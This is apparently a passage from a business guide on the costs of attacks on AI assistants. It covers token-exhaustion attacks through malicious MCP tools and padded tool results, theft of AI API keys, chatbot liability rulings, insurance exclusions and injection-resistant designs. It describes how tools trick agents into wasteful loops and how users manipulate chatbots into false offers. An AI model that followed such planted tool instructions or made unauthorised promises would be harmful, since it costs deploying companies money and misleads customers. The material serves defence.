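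A spending cap limits the loss from such an attack, but it also gives attackers a much easier way to take the assistant offline. Suppose the company in the example normally spends $110 a day and sets a daily cap of $220. An attacker can then add no more than $110 to the day's bill, but can do so with fewer than 400 very long requests, after which the assistant stops working for everyone.

A company's AI quota can also run out without an attack. In September 2024, Kaya and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen websites and found a visible chatbot on 162. The chatbot did not work on 37 of these sites, in 13 cases because the owner's OpenAI quota had run out. Nothing suggested an attack, and the owners may have underestimated demand or let their credit run down. A visitor would see the same broken chatbot if an attacker had used up the quota.

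All 13 used plugins that connect to the owner's own OpenAI account. Suppliers of other plugins pay the model's developer themselves and charge the website a regular fee that depends on usage. An owner with this arrangement is less likely to get an unexpected bill from the developer, but should still find out what happens if an attacker uses up the month's allowance.

### Tools and documents that keep an agent working

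An agent that uses tools can run up costs from a single question, because each tool call leads to another request to the model. A malicious tool can exploit this by repeatedly prompting the agent to take another step.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built such tools for a simulated agent. They used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to assistants, and changed only the text that the model sees. The attack worked like this:

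1. The agent calls the tool to answer a normal question.
2. The tool replies that the job has several stages and that the agent must write out a long list with each call. The list serves no purpose except to use up output tokens.
3. If the agent shortens the list, the tool reports an error and asks for it again.
4. After the last stage, the tool returns the genuine result and the agent answers the question.

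In the worst case, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per question instead of 87, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase among the six models was to about 65 times as many. The agents usually completed the task, so the user had little reason to complain, and standard filters seldom detected the attack. Limiting the length of each reply did not prevent it, because the agent wrote many replies.

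The 658-fold increase started from only 87 tokens, so at $10 per million tokens the longer output would cost 57 cents. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the multiples may not apply to current ones. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more realistic test of the agent OpenClaw, in which a malicious add-on increased token use only six- or sevenfold.

Zhang and colleagues studied how tool results add to the input bill. In their attacks, a tool returned a plausible answer padded with extra text. The agent's software kept the answer in the context, so the company paid for the padding again at every later step. If the starting context has P tokens and each result adds T, the total input over N steps is:

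N × P + N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 × T

The second part grows with the square of the number of steps, as in the long conversation above. In 243 runs with models from six families, the total input reached 14,293 times that of the first request in the largest case. The most expensive session still cost only $3.40, compared with at most 2.5 cents for a session without an attack.

An attack that adds only a few dollars per session can still produce a large bill, because customers trigger it. If a poisoned tool added $1 to the cost of each of 10,000 conversations a day, the company would lose $10,000 a day without the attacker sending any messages. Limiting each customer's messages would not help, since each customer may have asked only one reasonable question.

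The attacker has to control a tool that the company already uses, which is much harder than opening a chat window. Planting a document may be easier. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier attack called Overthink, which hides puzzles in text that an assistant retrieves. The model uses tokens on the puzzles before it answers the customer's question correctly. The maximum length of a single reply limits the cost, unlike in a tool loop.

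### Stolen credentials

A thief can also run up the bill without using the assistant. The thief needs only the company's API key, the secret code that links requests to its account with the model's developer. Requests sent directly to the model with a stolen key bypass the system prompt and the chat window's limits. The security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking in May 2024. Its report, *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), described thieves who were using stolen cloud credentials and probably meant to resell the access.

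Thieves find AI keys in many places. In October 2026, an intruder at the hosting company Railway searched customers' stored settings for names that suggested they held AI keys, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lost a key through an internal app whose login check had silently failed. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that the attacker asked an agent in the app to reveal the key. An assistant should therefore never be able to read its own key.

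Some owners did not know their key was valuable. A small Brazilian tyre shop had put a Google Maps key in the public code of its website, as Google's documentation allowed. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, someone from the business writes that the same key began to work for Google's Gemini models after Gemini became active on the project, and that this led to a $14,000 bill.

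Thieves can profit from stolen AI keys by reselling access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes research by Google's threat researchers and its security firm Mandiant on Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited access to AI models for about $60 a month. Google believes Jet Night can make a profit only by using stolen keys. One supplier of such keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours at a single victim's expense.

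Reports of LLMjacking often mix calculated maximums with real charges, and a charge is not always a loss. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) contains an estimate, for example, while Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, describes a bill that three developers in Mexico received in February 2026. The best-known figures measure different things:

| Source or victim | Amount | What it measures | Who paid |
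|---|---|---|---|
| Brucato, May 2024 | $46,080 a day | Calculated maximum | Nobody |
| Sysdig, September 2024 | Over $100,000 a day | Estimate for a more expensive model | Nobody |
| Victim cited by Sysdig, October 2024 | $30,000 in three hours | Reported charge | Not reported |
| Developers in Mexico | $82,314 in two days | Bill | Google had not reduced it when Maruccia wrote |
| METR | $600,000 in three weeks | Value of free credits | METR paid nothing |
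| Railway's customers | $740,000 | Estimated charges to many accounts | Some providers refunded customers, and Railway promised to cover the rest |
| Mandiant's cases, 2026 | Up to $1 million per victim | Charges before the thieves lost access | Not reported |

Brucato's figure is an estimate of the cost if a thief uses the maximum of 500,000 tokens a minute, all day, in four cloud regions. At an average price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, this comes to $8 a minute in each region, or $46,080 a day in total. Actual charges have since exceeded the estimate, with some of Mandiant's clients charged more than $100,000 in a single day.

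None of these reports shows that a victim paid the full amount, but victims cannot count on a refund. After the Railway theft, Amazon and Google began to refund customers, OpenAI reviewed claims individually, and the model-access service OpenRouter refused refunds under its terms of service. Google had been stricter with the Mexican developers, telling the press that customers are responsible for protecting their own keys. The developers normally spent $180 a month and feared that paying even a third of the bill could bankrupt them.

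A thief may also go unnoticed for a long time. METR regularly runs very large experiments, so weeks of heavy use by a thief did not stand out. Some thieves test a key with requests too small to trigger an alert, according to Help Net Security. Sysdig found others turning off request logging or avoiding accounts that had it on. Detailed logging may therefore deter some thieves as well as help investigators. A company should treat an unexpected change to its logging settings as a possible sign of theft.

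### What each control stops and what it costs customers

Many controls protect the chat window and do nothing about stolen keys. The table compares the main ones:

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Cost to genuine customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit per message and reply | Very expensive single requests | Many small requests, loops, stolen keys | Long complaints or detailed answers may be cut short |
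| Limit per user | Floods from one account or internet address | Attackers with many accounts, malicious tools, stolen keys | Heavy users have to wait, and people on a shared connection may block each other |
| Login | Anonymous abuse | Attackers who register, malicious tools, stolen keys | New shoppers may leave, and locked-out customers cannot get help |
| Step limit for agents | Long loops | A few very expensive steps, stolen keys | Long tasks may remain unfinished |
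| Budget alert | Nothing until someone responds | Charges before the response | None |
| Spending cap | Charges above the cap, including from stolen keys if it covers them | Charges below the cap | The assistant may stop for everyone |
| Cheaper model for simple questions | Part of the cost of free-riding and floods | Requests that look difficult, stolen keys | Worse answers when the software misjudges a question |

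A company should base the limits on its own records. If nearly all genuine conversations cost less than 5 cents, a 20-cent limit would affect few customers and still stop the 28-cent request in the first example. *Free Tier Abuse Economics* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends that per-user limits allow short bursts of heavy use, such as when a customer pastes in a long document, under a daily cost ceiling for each account.

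Agents need more flexible limits because some genuine tasks take many steps. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 tasks with a fixed budget of 10 cents each, and it completed 13. The agent completed 22 when the software released more money as it made progress. The software also checked the size of the context, its growth, the number of further steps and the total cost before each request. In replays of recorded attacks, these checks contained all 41 that relied on repeated steps. A real attacker could adapt by starting with small results or spreading the extra work across several tools, so the limits should apply to the whole task as well as to each tool.

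Shortening the history also saves money, but deleting earlier tool results can keep agents from completing tasks. On 12 tasks that required those results, agents completed only 2 when the software deleted them. When it compressed them instead, agents completed 10 with one provider's models and 11 with another's. Keeping everything in full raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%, even with cached tokens counted at their lower price.

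Cheaper models reduce the bill on ordinary days as well as during an attack. The company should test a cheaper model for resistance to prompt injection before switching to it, because saving a cent per conversation is worth little if the model follows an attacker's instructions.

A budget alert helps only if someone can act on it quickly. A theft of $100,000 a day costs more than $4,000 an hour, so waiting until morning to read an email could be expensive. The alert should go to someone on duty who has permission to cancel the key. Separate alerts for the total bill and the average cost per conversation would catch both a sudden theft and a slow increase in free-riding.

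The company still needs a hard cap in case nobody responds. A $1,000 cap would have allowed the Mexican developers more than five times their normal monthly spending and, if it had taken effect immediately, prevented over $81,000 in charges. Some settings that look like caps only send a warning, so the owner should ask the provider whether the setting stops requests and how quickly.

Separate keys and budgets make the resulting outage less harmful. If the public chatbot has its own key and budget, an attacker who uses up that budget does not stop the staff assistant. The company can reserve part of the chatbot's budget for logged-in customers, so anonymous visitors cannot spend all of it. As spending approaches the cap, the software can switch to a cheaper model and shorter replies. Once spending reaches the cap, customers should see a contact form or phone number instead of an error message.

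These caps may not stop a thief who has broader access to the company's cloud account. In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders switched on AI services that the company had switched off. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes a thief who kept creating and deleting accounts to get around rate limits. The account that runs the chatbot should therefore have no permission to create keys, switch on services or raise a cap. Staff should get an alert when anyone does these things, even at a company that does not use AI in its cloud account.

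An owner can test the spending cap and alert on a separate copy of the assistant, with the cap set to a few dollars. The tester sends long requests until spending reaches the cap, then notes when the alert arrived, whether the cap blocks further requests and what a customer would see. For an agent, a developer can add a harmless tool whose output always calls for another step and check that the software ends the task.

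## Estimating the reputational, legal and financial loss

A company whose API key was stolen can start estimating its loss from the provider's bill. The loss is harder to estimate when an assistant has insulted the company, misled customers or promised a discount, because the company has to add up refunds, working hours and cancelled orders, and guess what it lost from people who never came back.

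### What to count

| Part of the loss | How to estimate it | How reliable the estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds and honoured promises | Amount paid beyond what the customer was already owed | Good, because the accounts show it |
| Lost sales | Cancelled or missing orders, multiplied by the profit on each | Good when customers say why they cancelled, poor for people who never got in touch |
| Staff time | Hours spent on the incident, including answering customers while the assistant is off | Good if staff record their hours |
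| Repair | Suppliers' invoices, developers' hours and repeat tests | Good |
| Legal claims | Lawyers' fees, plus the likely payment multiplied by its probability | Poor until the case ends |
| Higher insurance costs | Extra premium for every year it lasts | Unknown until renewal |
| Lost trust | Fall in repeat purchases among affected customers | Poor |

Some of these losses overlap. When a customer loses trust and stops buying, the reputational loss and the lost sale are the same money, so the company should count it once. It should count lost profit, not lost revenue. A cancelled $1,000 order that would have cost $800 to fulfil is a loss of $200.

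A chatbot's promise may cost a company money even if no court has enforced it. In 2026 the chatbot of a BMW dealership in Toronto offered to buy back a customer's car for the amount still owed on its loan. Nobody had tampered with the chatbot. Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, puts the extra cost at about $5,000. Despite the word "Forced" in that headline, media scrutiny led the dealer to honour the offer, according to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026). In effect, the dealer paid a known sum to avoid a reputational loss it could not measure. It now leaves such transactions to people.

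### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's assistant faces 5,000 manipulation attempts a year, and 2% succeed. Each successful attempt costs the company $50 in staff time and small refunds, except for the one in a hundred that becomes public and costs $200,000.

The company can therefore expect 100 successes a year, of which 99 stay private and one becomes public:

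99 × $50 + 1 × $200,000 = $204,950

The expected loss is about $205,000 a year, and almost all of it comes from the one public case. But "one public case a year" is an average. The chance that any single attempt succeeds and becomes public is 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002. The chance that none of the 5,000 does so is 0.9998 multiplied by itself 5,000 times, which is about 37%. The other possibilities follow from the same calculation:

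| Public cases in a year | Share of years | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | $5,000 |
| One | 37% | $205,000 |
| Two | 18% | $405,000 |
| Three or more | 8% | $605,000 or more |

If the company budgets $205,000 every year and spends whatever is left over, it will be short in about a quarter of years. It needs to carry unspent money forward or have a reserve. Having $405,000 available would be enough in 92% of years, and $605,000 would be enough in 98%.

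A year without a public case is also weak evidence that the assistant is safe. Suppose a manager thinks the company is equally likely to average one public case a year or one every ten years. The chance of a year without a case is 37% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower. After one such year, the manager should be about 71% confident in the lower rate, which leaves about a 29% chance of the higher one. Even a company that averages one case a year has about a 5% chance of going three years without one.

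Successful attacks that nobody has posted online are a better guide because there are more of them. A fall from 100 to 50 a year would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The company can use this number only if it can recognise these attacks and looks for them equally hard each year.

The model also helps with spending decisions. Halving the $50 cost of an ordinary success would save about $2,500 a year, while halving the success rate would save about $102,500. On these figures, a control that costs $60,000 a year and halves the success rate is worth buying, even though the company would have no large loss in 37% of years without it.

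The most important inputs are the hardest to estimate. If one success in a thousand became public instead of one in a hundred, the expected loss would fall to about $25,000, and the same control would no longer pay for itself. A company should calculate the result using low, middle and high guesses, and see whether its decision changes.

The calculation also assumes that public cases are independent and cost the same. But people copy a trick once someone posts it, as they did with the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot. If cases came in groups of three but still averaged one a year, 72% of years would have no cases and the rest would have at least three. Costs may also be uneven. An average of $200,000 could mean that nine public cases in ten cost $20,000 and the tenth costs $1.82 million. A company that had seen only two or three of the $20,000 cases would badly underestimate its risk.

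### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Legal claims are one reason costs vary so much. The best-known ruling about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within days and spent months asking for the money. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused.

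The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. That reliance resulted in a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Another page on the site had the correct information, but this did not help the airline because it could not explain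 why customers should trust one part of its site more than another.

Moffatt won C$650.88, the difference between the price of the flights and the bereavement fare. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used, so the award should probably have been C$660.88.) With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

The decision is persuasive on who is responsible for a chatbot, but Air Canada made the case easier to decide by giving no information about what kind of chatbot it used and by relying on contract terms it didn't supply. A company that could show how it had tested its assistant would have a better argument on the third point, negligence.

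### An honest customer who gets a wrong answer

A German court went further in May 2026, in a case about the chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had asked the chatbot whether the company's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered that they were. Neither doctor held such a title, and the chatbot also gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist.

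Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had supplied it only with correct material, and that customers know AI makes mistakes. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all three arguments. It held that the chatbot was a technical tool the company used to communicate with customers, so its answers were the company's own commercial conduct. As evidence that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot, the judges pointed out that the company had easily fixed the problem after the complaint by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter for the word "specialist".

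The association only had to show that the answers were misleading and could influence a customer's decision, not that a patient had lost money. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each future violation, and to pay €260 towards the association's warning letter and the costs of the case. Aesthetify had already repaired the chatbot, but the court still saw a risk of repetition because the company had refused to sign an undertaking that carried a penalty.

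According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The ruling concerns unfair competition, but the lawyer Marian Klingebiel suggests in *Liability for AI* (2026) that the same principle could apply to other areas of law. Klingebiel also notes that wrong statements about prices or products can lead to contractual obligations and damages.

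DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) says the Canadian and German decisions may be signs that courts are effectively making companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they weren't careless. That fits the German ruling better than the Canadian one, in which Moffatt still had to prove negligence, although Rivers needed little evidence to find it.

Courts have also ruled on assistants run by AI developers. In 2026, a Munich court held Google responsible for false claims in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Google argued that users could check the linked sources. According to Connor's report for the broadcaster DW, the judges considered the summary a self-contained statement. Google said it would appeal.

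A chatbot gave a user in China the wrong location for a university campus, then generated text insisting that the answer was right and promising him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. City News Service reports that he sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and, unlike Moffatt, lost at first instance. He was using a general AI platform to look up facts about an institution the developer didn't run. A shop's chatbot that misstates the shop's own refund policy is much closer to Moffatt's case.

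DLA Piper found no comparable decision in the United States as of June 2026. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, as it holds a company responsible for its human staff. When budgeting, a company should assume it will have to compensate an honest customer who reasonably relied on a wrong answer.

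### A user who tricks the assistant

Moffatt's case is of little help to someone who manipulates an assistant into making an offer. They would probably fail on the fourth point, reasonable reliance, because it is hard to rely reasonably on a promise they dictated themselves. Cases where the persuasion resembles normal bargaining are harder to decide.

Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses an account that a British business owner posted on Reddit in February 2026. A customer spent about an hour persuading the company's chatbot to offer a discount and then keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot invented a coupon code. The checkout rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the order comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit, and no court ruled on the dispute.

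Hinojosa argues that companies should generally have to keep their chatbots' promises under the doctrine of apparent authority. A company can be bound by what it led a reasonable customer to believe its agent could do, even if the agent had no such permission. A chat window with the company's name and an official customer-service role could create that belief. But the belief must be reasonable, and a customer who pressured the chatbot for an hour and then had the code rejected should have had doubts. A customer who asked once and received a 15% discount would have a much stronger case.

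Companies can also weaken their own defence by letting assistants negotiate. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) treats the chatbot's agreement to sell a Chevrolet for one dollar as an obvious malfunction, but notes that companies are developing chatbots specifically to negotiate contracts. A business that advertises such a chatbot will find it harder to argue that customers should have known the chatbot could not make deals.

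The court in Hamm did not decide whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with slanted questions, because the consumer association had asked neutral ones.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL) drafted for countries to adopt, attempts a general rule for contracts. Where the parties have not agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result is not enough on its own to avoid this. Under this rule, blaming the chatbot is a poor defence. However, the same article leaves room for other rules on the consequences of attribution, so a company can accept that an offer was its own and still argue that the customer cheated.

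In the loss model, most promises that users trick a chatbot into making therefore count as successful attacks that cost the company little. The company may still choose to pay a small claim, because a lawyer's letter can cost more than the discount.

### An honest customer misled by someone else's tampering

Suppose a rival plants a false statement in a review, the assistant repeats it, and a customer buys the wrong product. The customer is as innocent as Moffatt was, but the company may be innocent too. None of the rulings above involved tampering by an outsider, so we have to infer the likely result from their reasoning.

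Under the test in Moffatt's case, the attack changes only one of the five points, which is whether the company was negligent. The company still owes the customer a duty of care, the answer is still wrong, and the customer still relied on it and lost money. A company would have a weak defence if it let anonymous reviews into its assistant's context without any checks, and a stronger one if it had tested for such attacks but fell victim to a new method.

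The German ruling contains arguments for both sides. The court distinguished between a company's own misleading conduct and a wrong committed by a third party, such as a seller on an online marketplace. In the second case, the company only has to take measures that are possible and reasonable. What is reasonable depends on the size of the danger, the importance of the interest at stake, the company's economic interest and the effort required.

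A company whose assistant repeated a planted lie would argue that the attacker was such a third party. The customer would answer that the company's own assistant wrote the reply, as in Hamm, so the company's care was irrelevant. The customer's argument is closer to what the court held. The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even under the more lenient test, because the question was easy to foresee and the answer easy to correct. A company would have to show that the attack was harder to anticipate or prevent.

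Under California's Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, which could include evidence of an outsider's attack. DLA Piper says defendants can also argue comparative fault, that someone else was partly to blame.

Records of a chatbot's tests, sources and changes could help the company in a dispute. The company may recover money from its chatbot supplier if their contract allows it, but the customer will probably claim against the company first. False information that an attacker plants in a chatbot can cost the company more than a promise the attacker tricks the chatbot into making, because every honest customer misled by the false information may have a claim.

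### How large a claim can become

Moffatt's award would barely affect a large company's accounts. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is suing Google for far more over errors in Google's AI search results. Nobody alleges tampering, but the case shows how far apart documented and claimed losses can be.

In September 2024, Wolf River's managers found that Google's AI answers falsely described the company as facing a lawsuit from the state's attorney general. PPC Land reports that the answers cited four sources, none of which mentioned Wolf River. Customers began to cancel: one withdrew from a $150,000 contract, and a non-profit ended projects worth $174,044. The company says competitors repeated the false claim to potential customers.

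| Wolf River's figure | Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Terminated contracts | About $388,000 | Cancellations supported by names, contract numbers and correspondence |
| Letter to Google, March 2025 | $24.7 million | Claimed loss for 2024 |
| Court disclosure, June 2025 | $110 million to $210 million | Estimated total damages |

The lowest estimate of total damages is more than 280 times the value of the documented cancellations. Part of the gap may reflect real losses, since many people who read a false accusation would hire another firm without Wolf River ever learning who they were. Because these lost customers cannot be identified, the larger figures are hard to verify. The value of the cancelled contracts may itself overstate the loss on those jobs, because the company no longer had to buy and install the panels.

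No court has accepted any of these amounts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that a federal judge sent Wolf River's case back to a Minnesota court in January 2026 on procedural grounds, because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. Law professor Eugene Volokh considers the claim stronger than earlier ones of its kind because Wolf River appears to have evidence of actual losses and is probably not a public figure, so it has less to prove.

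It also matters whether people believed the false statement. PPC Land contrasts the case with a radio host's claim against OpenAI, which a Georgia court rejected in 2025 because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false statement did not believe it. If a company's assistant is tricked into accusing a rival of fraud, the company should therefore worry more about a plausible accusation than an absurd one. Few people will cancel a contract because of a mocking poem, even though it may spread further online.

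The loss also depends on how long the error lasts. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the problem, but one search still produced the false accusation in November 2025, 14 months after Wolf River found it. A company estimating lost sales should count from the first false answer to the last, including any time after an attempted fix.

### Lost trust and share prices

Researchers do not appear to have published a share-price study or customer experiment on deliberate tampering with a company's assistant. A company so far has no reliable percentage to put into its loss model, and has reason to doubt any figure it is offered.

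Share prices are a poor measure of the loss from most of these incidents. In an event study, researchers estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then look for an unusual change in the days after bad news. If the company in the worked example were worth $1 billion, a $200,000 loss would be 0.02% of its value, but shares often move by 1% or more in a day for no obvious reason. An event study could detect an incident that made investors doubt the whole business, but a loss of several million dollars could cause no detectable change in the share price.

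It is also unclear whom customers would blame. They might see the company as a victim, or conclude that it had been careless to put the assistant online. The judges in Hamm reasoned that many people place particular trust in computer-generated answers because machines seem less prone to error than humans. The judges based this on their own understanding of consumers, and they did not consider how people feel about a company after an attack.

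After an incident, a company with enough customers can collect some evidence of lost business itself by comparing repeat purchases by people who received a corrupted answer with those of similar customers who did not. If 30% of 2,000 unaffected customers buy again but only 27% of 2,000 affected ones do, the difference is just large enough to distinguish from chance. At a profit of $40 per customer, losing those 60 customers means losing $2,400. The comparison leaves out people who only read about the incident, and they may far outnumber the affected customers after a public case.

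To study how customers assign blame, the company could describe the same invented incident to two groups of them, calling it a software error in one group and an attack in the other, and ask whether they would still buy. With 400 people in each group, the company could not reliably detect differences smaller than about seven percentage points. People may also act differently from how they say they would, so the result is more useful for choosing between explanations than for estimating losses in dollars.

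### What insurance may exclude

A company may expect its general liability policy, the standard business insurance against claims by other people, to cover some of these losses. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts common policy wording, produced three of them. National Law Review describes what each removes:

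| Exclusion | Removes cover for | Example involving an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Any of the examples below |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The assistant falsely accuses a rival of fraud |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the products and completed operations part | Wrong instructions for a product cause a fire |

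"Personal and advertising injury" is an insurance term that includes defamation. The exclusions apply only if the insurer adds them to the policy, so two companies with the same insurer may have different cover. National Law Review notes that courts have not yet tested the scope of the exclusions.

The exclusions matter less for a claim like Moffatt's. Overpaying for a ticket is neither an injury nor property damage, so a general liability policy would probably not have covered the claim even without the exclusions. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, is more likely to cover it, but according to National Law Review, an insurer may argue that an AI answer was not the professional service it agreed to insure.

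Cyber policies seem the most likely to cover deliberate attacks, but what they cover varies. Some may cover data breaches that involve AI. Many insurers, however, are adding AI exclusions to cyber policies too, including for "model manipulation", which could describe much of what an attacker does to an assistant. Others are offering separate policies or added clauses that expressly cover errors in AI output.

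Even a policy that expressly covers AI may have a low sublimit, a maximum for one type of loss within a larger policy. Suppose the company in the worked example buys a $1 million policy that pays at most $50,000 a year for AI incidents, after a deductible of $25,000 per incident. Ordinary successful attacks, which cost $50 each, fall below the deductible, so the policy pays nothing in the 37% of years without a public case. In the other 63%, it pays only $50,000, even if the whole loss is insurable. It therefore pays an average of about $32,000 a year.

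This policy helps least in years with large losses. In a year with three public cases, it reduces the loss only from $605,000 to $555,000. A higher sublimit would be worth more than a lower deductible, because the company can pay small losses itself.

Before renewing its insurance, the company should ask its broker in writing whether the policy covers an outsider who manipulates the assistant through normal conversation, since an insurer might not regard that as a break-in. It should also ask about planted documents, tampering by an employee, and whether the insurer must approve goodwill payments in advance. Otherwise, a dealer that responds to press attention by honouring its chatbot's offer may find that its insurer treats the payment as voluntary and will not reimburse it.

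## Designing an assistant to limit what injected text can do

Insurance may cover little of the damage from a manipulated assistant, but the company decides how much damage the assistant can do, because an attacker who takes control of the model gains only the abilities the company gave it. What the company allows the assistant to say and do therefore matters more than how it words the system prompt or which filter it chooses.

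### Four levels of freedom

| Design | What customers get | Worst result of a successful injection |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks from a list of fixed answers | Quick help with common questions, none with unusual ones | The wrong one of the company's own answers |
| The model picks passages from approved text | Accurate details, but no explanation or comparison | A missing passage, such as a safety warning |
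| The model writes freely | Explanations, comparisons and natural conversation | Insults, false promises or phishing links in the company's name |
| The model writes freely and uses tools | A finished task, such as a refund or a changed booking | All of the above, plus anything the tools permit |

In the second design, ordinary software displays the chosen passage unchanged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest this design for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their leaflets. Every word of the answer then comes from the leaflet, but a user could still persuade the model to leave out a relevant part, such as a warning about who should not take the drug.

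A company can mix these designs. It might let the assistant talk freely about which bottle suits a hiker, but display prices, refund terms and phone numbers from approved text. Using approved text also prevents some errors that don't involve an attack. If Air Canada's chatbot had displayed the airline's bereavement policy instead of describing it, Moffatt would have seen the rule against claiming after travel.

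Tools add the most risk. David C advises companies to ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. He writes that a language model may not suit the job if the company cannot tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards.

### Three designs for a furniture shop

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text must be unable to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. One of their examples is a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. Its knowledge base contains only the retailer's own material, so the main danger is the customer's message. The customer may want an embarrassing screenshot, or may be a victim who has pasted in someone else's malicious prompt. Such a prompt could make the chatbot look up the victim's data and send it to the attacker through a link.

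The simplest of their three designs adds a topic classifier, which separately checks whether the message is about furniture. It occasionally refuses a genuine question but otherwise has little effect on customers. However, it makes a single yes-or-no decision about the whole message, so an attacker can get past it by attaching an unrelated request to a genuine question, as Alonso did with the comics shop's chatbot.

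A stricter design, the action selector, limits the chatbot to preset actions. The company lists the requests it expects and an action for each. The software compares the customer's message with the listed requests, for example by using embeddings, then runs the matching action and sends the result straight to the customer. An attacker may be able to trigger the wrong action, but the company should have listed only safe ones. The drawback is that the chatbot rejects legitimate requests the company didn't anticipate.

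The third design, context minimisation, lets the model write the reply but first removes the customer's words. Suppose someone asks for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the message, including the discount instruction, and the model writes its reply from the query and the results. This would probably have prevented the one-dollar Chevrolet deal, which relied on Bakke's earlier instruction still being in the model's context.

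The reply cannot use anything the query left out, which makes the conversation less natural. An injection could also survive if the query allows free text. In a medical example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prevent this by limiting the model's summary to fixed fields. A shop could do the same with fields for the product, size and delivery date.

In one proposed design for assistants that use customer reviews, a model reads each review separately and can only assign it fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". Other software then adds up the results. A malicious instruction in a review can change only that review's categories, which the attacker could also do by writing a flattering review. Someone with many accounts could still distort the totals, and customers don't see unusual details that fit no category.

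### Assistants that must read before they act

Some assistants have to read untrusted text in the middle of a task. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model decides on its tool calls before it reads that text. If a manager asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a colleague, the model plans to read the calendar and then send that colleague one email. A malicious calendar entry cannot add another email or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

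The dual-LLM pattern splits the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. It stores its answer under a label, such as "customer's address", which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading the answer. Ordinary software replaces the label with the answer when it runs the tool.

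CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, adds rules about the answers themselves. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks these records and allows or refuses the call. For example, a policy could block an email that would send private data to an address from a stranger's document.

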